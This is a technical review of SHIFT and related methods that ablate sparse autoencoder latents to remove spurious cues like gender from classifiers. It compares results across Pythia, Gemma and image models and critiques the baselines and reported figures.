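| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
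| Latent skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Concept bottleneck probing is a competing method that uses a list of keywords. The two skylines ablate as many units as SHIFT, but choose them by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, which SHIFT does not use. The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set with the correct profession labels.

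To compare the methods, it helps to calculate how much of the gap between the original classifier and the oracle each one closes:

share closed = (method − original) / (oracle − original)

For SHIFT on Pythia, this is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 86 per cent.

| Share of gap closed (%) | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
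| Concept bottleneck probing | 69 | 82 | 64 | 91 |
| SHIFT | 86 | 30 | 76 | 42 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Neuron skyline | 44 | −10 | 25 | −17 |
| Latent skyline | 86 | 48 | 57 | 51 |

Retraining after ablation closes the whole gap in profession accuracy on both models. Ablation alone had already closed most of the gap on Pythia, but most of the improvement on Gemma comes from retraining.

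### What the classifiers still use

The profession and gender scores together contain more information than either alone. Call a biography typical if it is of a male professor or a female nurse, and atypical otherwise. On a typical biography, a correct guess about profession is also a correct guess about gender. On an atypical one, exactly one of the two guesses is correct. Since half the balanced set is typical, profession accuracy P and gender accuracy G satisfy

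accuracy on typical biographies = P + G − ½

accuracy on atypical biographies = P − G + ½

For the original Pythia classifier, these are 99.3 and 24.5 per cent. A researcher who tested it on new biographies of male professors and female nurses would have seen almost perfect accuracy and no sign of a problem.

After SHIFT with retraining, the Pythia classifier is 95.1 per cent accurate on biographies that fit the old pattern and 91.1 per cent accurate on those that don't. The Gemma figures are 97.4 and 92.6 per cent, and the Pythia oracle's are 92.4 and 93.6. The retrained classifiers match the oracles' overall accuracy, but a gap of four or five points remains between the two groups of biographies. Some trace of gender probably remained after ablation, and retraining would have favored using it, because gender still predicted the label perfectly in the training data.

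The same arithmetic explains why SHIFT without retraining did so poorly on Gemma. Its accuracy was 77.5 per cent on typical biographies and 74.5 on atypical ones, so it hardly depended on gender any more. Yet its accuracy on the worst group was only 50 per cent. That group must be one of the two atypical ones, and the other must then be at about 99 per cent, so the classifier was predicting one profession far too often. This would be expected if ablation had shifted all the scores in one direction. The regression had learned its cut-off with 43 influential latents active, and retraining could set a new one.

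The latent skyline's reported worst-group accuracy on Pythia, 62.9 per cent, looks wrong, because its other two scores would then require another group to have an accuracy above 100 per cent. Either the team measured the groups on different biographies or there is a mistake, so SHIFT's apparent advantage over the skyline in the worst group is unreliable. Their tie at 88.5 per cent on profession is more informative, as it suggests that selecting latents by reading them worked about as well as selecting them with gender labels. On Gemma, selecting with labels worked somewhat better.

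Ablating random latents had essentially no effect, so the choice of latents matters. But this control is easy to beat, because most latents in a large dictionary are rarely active and have little effect on any classifier. A harder control, which the published comparison doesn't include, would ablate every latent on the list without anyone inspecting them, and then retrain. On Gemma that would mean ablating 46 latents instead of 43, and the retrained regression could still use everything that wasn't on the list. If this control did as well as SHIFT, the person's judgement would have contributed little in this test.

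### Why the training data can't settle the matter

When gender and profession coincide in every training example, nothing in the examples shows which of the two a classifier is meant to predict. Let p(t) be the correct profession for biography t, and let g(t) be the profession that gender alone would suggest. In the ambiguous set, p(t) = g(t) for every biography, so for any loss function ℓ

Σⱼ ℓ(p(tⱼ), yⱼ) = Σⱼ ℓ(g(tⱼ), yⱼ)

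The two rules have the same loss, and adding more biographies of this kind would not change that. Training ends up closer to one rule than the other depending on which property is easier to extract from the activations, not on what the researcher wants.

Several standard remedies fail for the same reason. Reweighting requires examples of male nurses to upweight, and concept erasure requires labels that distinguish gender from profession. In *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, a commenter suggests the DivDis algorithm, which trains several classifiers to fit the same labels using different information. Choosing among them is still necessary, and DivDis uses validation data to do it.

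The missing information must therefore come from outside the training set. Inspecting the classifier isn't enough on its own, because the latents show that it uses pronouns but not whether it should. Suppose somebody wanted a gender classifier and had only these biographies of male professors and female nurses. The training data, the classifier and the list of 67 latents would all be the same, but this person would keep the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues ablated and remove the other 12, only because they know the classifier is meant to predict gender.

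Marks distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the hard version, the researcher sees only inputs on which the good and bad classifiers agree. In the relaxed version, the researcher also sees unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers may disagree, such as biographies of male nurses without profession labels. Marks presents SHIFT as a solution to a simple case of the hard version.

A reader objected that SHIFT is closer to the relaxed version, because the SAEs were trained on a huge general collection of text that must include plenty of male nurses, and people interpreted the latents using texts from the same collection. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would have made the latents about as easy to interpret, since anyone can recognise a latent that is active only on female pronouns. Those biographies couldn't rule out a latent that is active on "she" only when it refers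 to a nurse, but Marks considered that far-fetched.

Marks is probably right about this dataset, because gender and profession mostly show up in different words. "She" and "surgery" are separate tokens, so their latents are active in different places even if every surgical nurse in the data is a woman. A cue such as writing style would be harder to separate from the content, because both are spread over the same words. Training the SAE and interpreting its latents might then both require general text in which style and content vary independently.

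### Twenty keywords instead of latents

Concept bottleneck probing also brings in outside information, but as a short list of concepts that people have named. The classifier has to base its decision on these concepts. The method comes from *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023). *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that might label a healthy old person's chest X-ray as Covid because of the patient's age. If age isn't among the concepts, the classifier has less opportunity to use it.

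Older versions needed examples labelled for each concept. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed that requirement, and the version that Marks and colleagues built for text doesn't need such labels either. They chose ten keywords related to nursing, such as "hospital", "triage" and "medication", and ten related to professors, such as "tenure", "dissertation" and "sabbatical". They ran each keyword through the language model and took its activation vector uᵢ. The vectors all pointed in similar directions, so they subtracted the average vector ū. Each biography, with averaged activation vector x, then gets 20 scores:

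zᵢ = cos(x, uᵢ − ū)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A logistic regression trained on the ambiguous set predicts profession from these 20 scores.

This regression trains after the restriction is in place, so it is fairest to compare it with SHIFT after retraining. SHIFT's profession accuracy is 9.8 points higher on Pythia and 4.8 points higher on Gemma. But the keywords took perhaps a few minutes to write, while SHIFT required a full set of SAEs and a person to read dozens of latents. The team put some effort into the regression, choosing the vector scaling that performed better. A longer or better list of keywords might narrow the gap further.

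On Pythia, the keyword method correctly classified 93.4 per cent of typical biographies and 73.2 per cent of atypical ones, so it still relied partly on gender. This is probably because the model's vector for "nurse" has a female component, so information about gender passes through the bottleneck. On Gemma, the figures were 90.3 and 90.1 per cent, so the keywords removed the influence of gender more completely than SHIFT with retraining did, though with some loss of accuracy.

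None of the 20 words in the keyword method concerns gender, so the person who writes the list doesn't need to know that gender is a problem. A researcher using SHIFT chooses which of the classifier's existing cues to drop, while one using a bottleneck chooses which cues to allow. Both methods can remove a cue that nobody knew about in advance, but only SHIFT shows the researcher what the cue was.

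### What SHIFT does without

SHIFT uses no gender labels, and neither the original training nor the retraining includes any male nurses or female professors. This is an achievement, since most methods for removing a spurious cue need such examples. However, besides the profession labels, SHIFT needs a person to judge each of the 67 latents, and those judgements are also labels, applied to latents instead of biographies. Making 67 yes-or-no judgements is worth the effort where atypical examples are impossible to collect, but not obviously where somebody could find a few hundred biographies of male nurses.

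For Gemma, Marks and colleagues also used the balanced set to choose the layer, which a real user with only the ambiguous set couldn't do. Many layers did equally well on the ambiguous set, so they picked one where the original classifier did worst on the balanced set, to leave the most room for improvement. This makes the improvement look larger than it might at a typical layer. A real user also wouldn't know how bad the classifier was to begin with, or whether SHIFT had fixed it.

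### A known cue and easy latents

The test used only two small models, with the same task and the same cue. Later work has extended the evidence. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the choice of latents, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar accuracy on the biographies using a different method for finding influential latents.

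A more basic weakness is that the people who judged the latents already knew the cue. Marks and colleagues built the ambiguous set around gender and then read the latents themselves, although they write that SHIFT works even when nobody knows the cue ahead of time. They acknowledge that different people may label latents differently. Someone who knew only that the task was to separate nurses from professors would surely have questioned a latent for "he". A latent for caring language could be harder to judge, because it might reflect what nurses do or how people write about women. A blind test would give the lists of latents to people who know only the task, include some classifiers with no planted cue, and count how often the judges ablate something useful.

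The comparison with neurons is also incomplete. The team meant to run SHIFT with neurons instead of latents, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. One responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences and to sentences containing capital letters or numbers, which doesn't show whether it relates to gender or profession. They used the neuron skyline instead. It did badly, they say, because the neurons most involved in gender were also useful for profession.

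That explanation is plausible, but ablating 55 neurons is not equivalent to ablating 55 latents. In the team's experiments on subject-verb agreement in Pythia, about 100 latents accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. A fair neuron skyline might require ablating several hundred neurons. Arora and colleagues also later succeeded with neurons from a different point in the model, which is another reason not to treat this comparison as final.

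The most damaging criticism is that this dataset may be too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* repeats the Pythia experiment, ablating different subsets of the 55 latents. Ten of them belong to the SAE for token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before its first layer. Ablating only these ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3 per cent, nearly as good as ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave a profession accuracy of 84 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 58.5 per cent. Much of SHIFT's success therefore came from latents that can respond only to individual tokens, such as "she".

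If so, deleting the gendered words might have the same effect. In the post, an ordinary probe was trained on the ambiguous set after pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" were removed from the biographies. At an early layer, it reached 93.7 per cent on profession and 89.2 per cent in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At the layer Marks and colleagues used, word deletion reached only 86.5 per cent, and a user without balanced data might not have known which layer to choose. The remaining words can also still indicate gender. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles from all 28 occupations, the gaps in accuracy between men and women shrank but did not disappear.

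Marks accepted the main criticism, that a simple method with the same information can match SHIFT on this task. Marks pointed out that SHIFT may have worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail on the same subtle cues as word deletion. The Gemma result is weak evidence against this. The team used no embedding latents there and still matched the oracle after retraining, but latents in early layers can still be little more than word detectors. Marks also noted that SHIFT can reveal a cue that nobody had noticed, whereas a person has to know the cue before deleting its words.

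A person reading the latents could also fail to identify subtler cues. Marks calls the reading task in the biographies experiment trivial and describes a much harder case. Suppose a classifier should recognise true statements but has learned to recognise statements that intelligent people believe. Someone inspecting it might find a latent for one or the other but would have no good way to tell which, since both would be active on the same easy, familiar facts. Marks expects SHIFT to fail completely at that step.

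Marks is more hopeful about classifiers meant to detect whether something has really happened, not just whether sensors report it. If a classifier is supposed to judge whether a vault is secure but its decision always depends on latents about the vault's cameras, a person could recognise the problem without having to tell truth from belief.

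## Later tests of ablation on text and images

SHIFT needs a person to read dozens of latents, so it is slow to repeat on another SAE or dataset. Later researchers replaced that person with a calculation, which let them compare hundreds of SAEs. Others tried to build better SAEs, to find the influential latents with less computation, or to use ablation on image classifiers. Most of this work confirms that ablating latents can remove a cue, but much of it uses labels for the cue to choose which latents to ablate.

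### From SHIFT to an automatic benchmark

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), co-written by Marks, turned SHIFT into a test of SAE quality called Spurious Correlation Removal. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made it one of eight tests for comparing SAEs.

The test needs texts with two yes-or-no labels, such as profession and gender. The tester trains a linear classifier on a biased set in which the two labels always coincide. The tester also trains a separate probe to predict the cue, then scores each latent i by how much it contributes to that probe:

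Iᵢ = (vᵢ · w)(āᵢ⁺ − āᵢ⁻)

Here vᵢ is the latent's direction and w holds the cue probe's weights, so vᵢ · w is the change in the probe's output for each unit of activation. The other factor is the latent's average activation on texts with the cue minus its average on texts without it. Suppose a latent for "she" has vᵢ · w = 0.5 and an average activation of 2.0 in women's biographies and 0.2 in men's. Its score is 0.5 × (2.0 − 0.2) = 0.9. A latent for commas with the same vᵢ · w but equal averages in both groups would score zero. Calculating this score takes much less computation than estimating indirect effects, because the probe is linear and uses activations from the same layer as the SAE.

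The tester sets the k latents with the largest absolute scores to zero and measures the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data. The final score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base and A_abl are the accuracies before and after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended property. The score is the share of the gap between A_base and A_oracle that ablation closes, the same measure used above to compare SHIFT with competing methods. A score of 0 means ablation didn't improve accuracy, and 1 means it raised accuracy to the oracle's level.

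For example, the 2024 team repeated the nurse and professor experiment on Pythia-70M with a TopK SAE, which keeps only the K largest activations. Accuracy at predicting profession rose from 59 to 90 per cent. If the oracle's accuracy is 93 per cent, as in the original experiment, the score is (90 − 59)/(93 − 59), or about 0.91.

That result came from a single SAE at layer 4, while the original set of SAEs, spread over many parts of the model, reached 88 per cent. The single SAE needed no latents for token embeddings, though its own latents may still respond mainly to gendered words.

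### What the score measures

Training the cue probe requires cue labels, so Spurious Correlation Removal measures how well an SAE separates two concepts, not whether someone can remove a cue without labels for it. The labels must also come from texts where the cue and the task label don't always coincide. In these respects the benchmark resembles the latent skyline of Marks and colleagues rather than SHIFT.

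The benchmark's developers wanted to compare SAEs with each other, so this is not a flaw. The 2024 paper states that it doesn't aim to improve on existing concept-erasure methods, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of their eight tasks. But a high score is weak evidence that SAEs can do something supervised methods cannot.

The results on Gemma-2-2B show that the score depends little on which property is spurious. The biased classifier for that model had mostly learned profession, so the 2024 team ablated latents for profession and measured the improvement in predicting gender. The table gives accuracy on balanced data, in percent, before and after ablation, for the best result with any SAE they tested.

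| Model | Professions | Property ablated | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor, nurse | Gender | 77 → 52 | 72 → 91 |
| Pythia-70M | Architect, journalist | Gender | 86 → 53 | 63 → 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor, nurse | Profession | 64 → 83 | 86 → 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect, journalist | Profession | 69 → 94 | 80 → 55 |

Before ablation, the two accuracies in each row add up to 149 or 150. Their sum can't exceed 150, because accuracy on typical biographies equals the sum minus 50 and can't exceed 100. A classifier trained on the biased set can therefore gain accuracy on one property only by losing it on the other.

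Marks and colleagues had found the opposite on the same model, where their classifier relied mostly on gender. The 2024 paper suggests batch size, the number of examples processed before each weight update, as one reason for such differences. With a large batch size, the Gemma probe's gender accuracy was below 55 per cent. The probe hardly used gender, so ablation had little to remove. The team chose a smaller batch size to make the probe use both properties.

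The size of the problem, and so the apparent benefit of removing it, therefore depends partly on arbitrary training choices.

### A language model as the reader

The 2024 paper also tested a version closer to SHIFT. This version ranked latents by their contribution to the biased classifier rather than to a cue probe, and it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the human reader. For each latent, the model received five passages that activated the latent and the five words the latent's direction made most likely to come next. The model then scored the latent from 0 to 4 for its relation to each concept on a list.

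This version can work without labelling any text for gender. However, the sample prompt lists gender among the concepts to score, so the language model didn't have to identify the cue itself. The researchers also used their own labels for 60 latents to refine the prompt. They measured their agreement with the language model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.44 means agreement on 72 per cent of latents.

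The researchers compared SAEs' scores with and without the language-model filter and found a correlation of 0.81. They concluded that the test without the filter, which takes less computation, is a good substitute, and SAEBench uses only the cue probe. This is reasonable for ranking SAEs, although about a third of the variation in one score is unexplained by the other (1 − 0.81² ≈ 0.34). The correlation also compares SAEs rather than choices of latents, so it doesn't show that a reader without cue labels would choose the latents selected with the cue probe.

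### Which SAEs separate concepts best

SAEBench covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mainly for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Its removal test uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the cue, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the cue. The main results come from ablating 20 latents, a number the researchers chose as practical for a person to inspect.

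Matryoshka SAEs did best on Gemma-2-2B. They learn concepts at several levels of generality, so a broad concept such as "female" can keep its own latent even when the dictionary also has latents for narrower concepts. They reconstructed activations slightly worse than some rivals, so reconstruction quality does not reliably predict how well an SAE removes a cue. Their advantage disappeared on the smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think small models may not represent professions and demographics well enough for the test to work.

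For most other designs, a larger dictionary made removal worse. The published SAEs for Gemma, which range from about 16,000 to a million latents, showed the same pattern. The researchers' main explanation is that a larger dictionary splits one concept into many narrower latents, so ablating 20 of them removes less of the cue. As a hypothetical example, a small SAE might have one latent for female pronouns, while a large one has separate latents for female pronouns in sports reports, obituaries and medical texts. Larger dictionaries still did worse when the researchers ablated anywhere from 5 to 500 latents, so the fixed limit of 20 doesn't explain the decline.

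A related fault, feature absorption, could leave a cue in place unnoticed. Training rewards an SAE for using few latents, so if "actress" has its own latent, the latent for "female" may stay inactive on that word. A person who finds and ablates the "female" latent would reasonably think that they had removed the gender cue, but the classifier could still learn gender from "actress". The largest available SAE therefore may not be the best one for SHIFT, even though larger SAEs have latents that are easier to describe.

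### Specialised and combined SAEs

An SAE can also fail because it lacks latents for what matters in a particular dataset. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) addressed this in *Decoding Dark Matter* by further training general SAEs on text from the relevant field. For the biographies, they used five examples to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from the Pile, then trained the Pythia-70M SAEs on that text for one pass. The table shows percentage accuracies on the balanced set.

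| SAEs | Profession | Worst group | Profession, retrained | Worst group, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 76.0 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 88.5 | 93.4 | 89.5 |
| General, one-eighth size | 80.5 | 48.6 | 80.0 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, one-eighth size | 89.6 | 78.8 | 93.2 | 88.5 |

The main result is a 12.5-point gain in accuracy on the worst group, but there are two reasons to doubt its size. First, the specialised classifier's gender accuracy was 53.4 per cent, so its accuracy on male nurses and female professors together was 90.2 − 53.4 + 50 = 86.8 per cent. The worst group can't exceed that average, so the reported worst-group accuracy of 88.5 per cent must be wrong unless the team measured it on different biographies. Second, the scores for the general SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues got with hand-picked latents, but Muhamed, Diab and Smith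 say they chose latents by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set. If they copied the earlier scores, the comparison mixes two ways of choosing latents.

After retraining, the gain from specialised SAEs shrank to half a point. The results for the smaller SAEs are more persuasive. The researchers kept only the first 4,096 of 32,768 latents to imitate a dictionary that lacks relevant ones, and ablation then worked badly even with retraining. Specialised training recovered almost all of the lost performance. A user whose SAE has no good latents for a field can therefore improve the SAE with unlabelled text.

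Muhamed and colleagues used much more information to choose the latents in this experiment than SHIFT uses. They ranked the latents with gender labels on balanced data, then used profession labels on a development set to decide how many to ablate, from 1 to 200. It would be useful to know whether the specialised latents are also easier for a person to judge without those labels.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combine several SAEs instead of improving one. Their motivation is that two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn partly different latents. Their simpler method, naive bagging, averages the reconstructions x̂ⱼ of J such SAEs:

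x̂ = (1/J) Σⱼ x̂ⱼ

This is equivalent to joining the dictionaries into one and dividing every activation by J. In their other method, boosting, each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed:

rⱼ = x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂ⱼ₋₁)

They report that ensembles remove spurious correlations better than a single SAE. Boosting may help because a trace of the cue in the first SAE's error can become a latent in a later SAE, where a person can ablate it. Bagging makes more work for that person, who has to find the cue's latent in every SAE. If eight SAEs each have a latent for female pronouns, ablating one removes only an eighth of their combined contribution.

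### Finding influential latents by regression

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (June 2026) keeps the human reader but replaces the first step of SHIFT. Its method, CircuitLasso, averages the latents' activations at one layer over each biography and fits a regression that predicts profession:

minimise over β: loss(y, β · z) + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|

Here z holds the averaged activations and y is the profession. The penalty λ pushes most of the weights βᵢ to zero. A person reads the latents with the largest weights and zeroes out those related to gender. The regression then predicts profession from the rest. In the retrained version, the researchers fit the classifier again without the gender latents.

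Unlike SHIFT, CircuitLasso doesn't turn the latents back into an activation vector. Its classifier doesn't receive the SAE's reconstruction error, so any gender information in that error can't affect its predictions. This may be why CircuitLasso's gender accuracy on Pythia-70M was 50.1 per cent, compared with 54.0 for SHIFT.

The paper also extends the biographies test to Gemma-2-9B. The table gives percentage accuracies on the balanced set.

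| Method | Profession: Pythia-70M | Profession: Gemma-2-2B | Profession: Gemma-2-9B | Worst group: Pythia-70M | Worst group: Gemma-2-2B | Worst group: Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.1 | 94.7 | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Linear probe on latents | 84.0 | 90.5 | 95.0 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
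| SHIFT | 88.5 | 72.8 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 75.8 | 50.5 | 69.8 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 | 95.1 | 96.9 | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.1 | 95.7 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

Ablation without retraining does poorly on both Gemma models. On the larger one, SHIFT closes 25 per cent of the gap in profession accuracy and CircuitLasso 43 per cent, while concept bottleneck probing closes 96 per cent. With retraining, both ablation methods close the whole gap, but concept bottleneck probing still matches CircuitLasso on worst-group accuracy and is only about two points behind on profession accuracy. Ablation's advantage over a list of named concepts was large on Pythia-70M but is almost gone on the largest model tested.

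The linear probe also comes close to the retrained methods on both Gemma models. According to the paper, it is a k-latent SAE probe on the same latents, with the irrelevant ones set to zero, so it still depends on someone judging which latents are irrelevant. It differs from retrained CircuitLasso mainly in how it selects and weights the remaining latents. The similar results therefore suggest that the exact regression matters less than which latents the classifier can use.

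Differences of about a point in this table mean little. For example, the other scores of the retrained CircuitLasso classifier on Gemma-2-2B imply an average accuracy of 92.3 per cent on male nurses and female professors. Its worst-group accuracy cannot be higher than that average, but is reported as 92.9 per cent.

The paper's main claim is about speed rather than accuracy. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908. These times exclude the work of interpreting the latents each method selected, which numbered 59 and 71 respectively. At one minute per latent, a person would need about an hour with either method, so saving 13 minutes of computing would matter little to somebody fixing a single classifier. It would matter more for larger models or many classifiers.

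CircuitLasso uses no gender labels for the biographies, but the researchers looked specifically for latents related to gender. It therefore has the same weakness as the original SHIFT experiment, where the people inspecting the latents also knew the cue in advance.

### Image classifiers

Images are a harder test in one respect, because a background is harder to delete than the word "she". Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues tested ablation on two standard image datasets in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a conference paper from April 2026. ISIC contains photographs of skin tumours. Half of the benign tumours are shown with a coloured bandage, compared with only 0.5 per cent of the malignant ones, so a classifier can learn to treat a bandage as a sign that a tumour is benign. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In its training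 set, 95 per cent of water birds appear over water and 95 per cent of land birds over land.

The researchers trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on each dataset, and then trained an SAE on the activations just before the final layer. They marked which images in a small labelled set contained the cue and calculated the correlation between each latent's activation and these marks. They selected the 1 per cent of latents with the highest correlations, without interpreting them. They then set these latents to zero, reconstructed the activations from the rest, and passed the reconstructed activations to the classifier's unchanged final layer.

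For comparison, they used two established methods that rely on the same kind of labels. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the final layer on data balanced across the groups, and SUBG trains on an equal number of examples from each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with 25 or 200 labelled images for each combination of class and cue.

| Dataset and classifier | Untreated | DFR, 25 | SUBG, 25 | SAE, 25 | DFR, 200 | SUBG, 200 | SAE, 200 |
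|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 52.8 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 58.9 |
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 20.6 | 27.7 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 58.1 | 74.8 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 72.1 | 50.3 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 78.4 | 59.0 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 76.2 | 83.6 |

The best result was with ResNet50 on ISIC, where the worst-performing group is malignant tumours with a bandage. The untreated classifier missed two thirds of them, and ablating latents reduced this to a quarter. With 25 labels per group, both competing methods did worse than the untreated classifier.

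More labels hardly changed the SAE method's results on ResNet50, because it uses labels only to rank latents. The other two methods use labels to fit a classifier, which takes more examples but can perform better. With 200 labels per group, DFR did almost as well as the SAE method on both datasets with ResNet50. On AlexNet, both other methods beat the SAE method on ISIC with 200 labels, and on Waterbirds with any number of labels. Ahsan and colleagues suggest that the SAE method is most consistent when particular latents clearly represent the cue.

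The most distinctive result used labelled images from only one class. With 25 benign tumours that had bandages and 25 that did not, muting raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy on ISIC to 74.3 per cent. Within a single class, a latent can't correlate with the cue merely because it tracks the class, so these images are enough to find the cue. Neither rival method could learn to separate benign from malignant tumours using only benign ones. Needing only one class could matter in medicine, where images of a rare disease with a particular cue may be hard to find. But the paper doesn't test a simpler alternative that needs no SAE, which is to train an ordinary probe for bandages on the same 50 images and remove its direction from the activations.

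It also lacks some simpler controls. The researchers say that muting the classifier's own neurons would harm it badly, but they don't report trying this, or muting 1 per cent of latents at random. The random control would be especially useful because accuracy plateaued and stayed level until they had muted more than 70 per cent of the latents. This makes the method easy to use, since the exact percentage doesn't matter, but it also means most latents contribute little to the classifier's decisions.

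The reported uncertainty, often a few tenths of a point, is probably too small as well, because it covers only variation across three training runs. The test set has 100 images per group, so an accuracy of 75 per cent has a standard error of about four points from the choice of images alone. The 41-point improvement for ResNet50 on ISIC is far too large to be due to chance in sampling, but small differences between methods could be.

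### SAEs with mostly random directions

If removing a cue works because an SAE has found the model's own concepts, an SAE with random directions should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested a similar idea with three restricted kinds of SAE. In the first, the latents' directions were random and fixed. In the second, the directions had to stay close to their random starting values, as in the earlier test of descriptions. In the third, the encoder's weights, which determine what activates each latent, were random and fixed.

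Their editing test, RAVEL, checks whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. For instance, it copies some latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still associates it with the French language. The table gives the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Causal editing | Probe accuracy, one latent | Probe accuracy, five latents | Variance explained |
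|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Random directions, fixed | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Random encoder, fixed | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

The restricted SAE that scored 0.73 on editing was only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which leaves more freedom than it might seem. If r is a latent's random starting direction and g is a gender direction perpendicular to it, training can move the latent to

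v = 0.8r + 0.6g

This vector has length one and meets the limit, but its cosine similarity with g is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A latent "close to its random start" can therefore still learn a good deal about gender. SAEs with completely fixed directions or encoders did clearly worse at editing.

Even so, the check seriously weakens the case for treating a good editing score as proof that an SAE has found the model's concepts. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the largest possible similarity with g fell to about 0.31, but the editing score fell only to 0.68. At layer 19, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test barely distinguished them.

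The implications for removing cues are less clear, because Korznikov and colleagues did not run Spurious Correlation Removal. RAVEL trains a mask to choose which latents to copy, and the mask can combine many imperfect latents into a successful edit. A cue test usually sets only a few latents to zero, so it succeeds only if those latents contain nearly all of the cue. Ablating the latent v above at an activation of 5 would subtract 3 units of gender but also 4 units of the unrelated direction r. Partly random SAEs should therefore do worse at removing cues than at editing, especially when the tester can ablate only 20 latents. The gap in five-latent probing, 0.85 against 0.72, also suggests this.

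In a related experiment, SAEBench compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a copy of the model with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model did significantly better on Spurious Correlation Removal, so the score depends on something the language model has learned. However, this experiment randomised the language model instead of the SAE, and probes on a random model are less accurate to begin with.

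In another test from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, an untrained SAE did fairly well at disrupting the probe for one class while leaving the others intact. The SAE had about 9,000 latents active at once, far too many for a person to interpret, and the test had no language-model filter. Tests that choose latents by formula can therefore give good scores to an SAE that is useless to a human reader.

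The improvements on the biographies still count, because a classifier that labels male nurses correctly after ablation is better whether or not its latents match the model's own concepts. But the random baselines weaken the explanation for why ablation works, so there is less reason to expect it to work on untested cues. Running Spurious Correlation Removal on the partly random SAEs, with 20 ablated latents, would show how much of the benefit depends on directions learned in training.

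## Removing a cue without a sparse autoencoder

Established methods for making a classifier ignore a cue differ mainly in the information they need: cue labels, a few examples in which the cue and the task label disagree, or a person's knowledge of the task. Many researchers have tested them on the biographies, usually with all 28 occupations and the natural mix of men and women. This is easier than the problem SHIFT was designed for, in which every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man.

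### Erasing a cue that has labels

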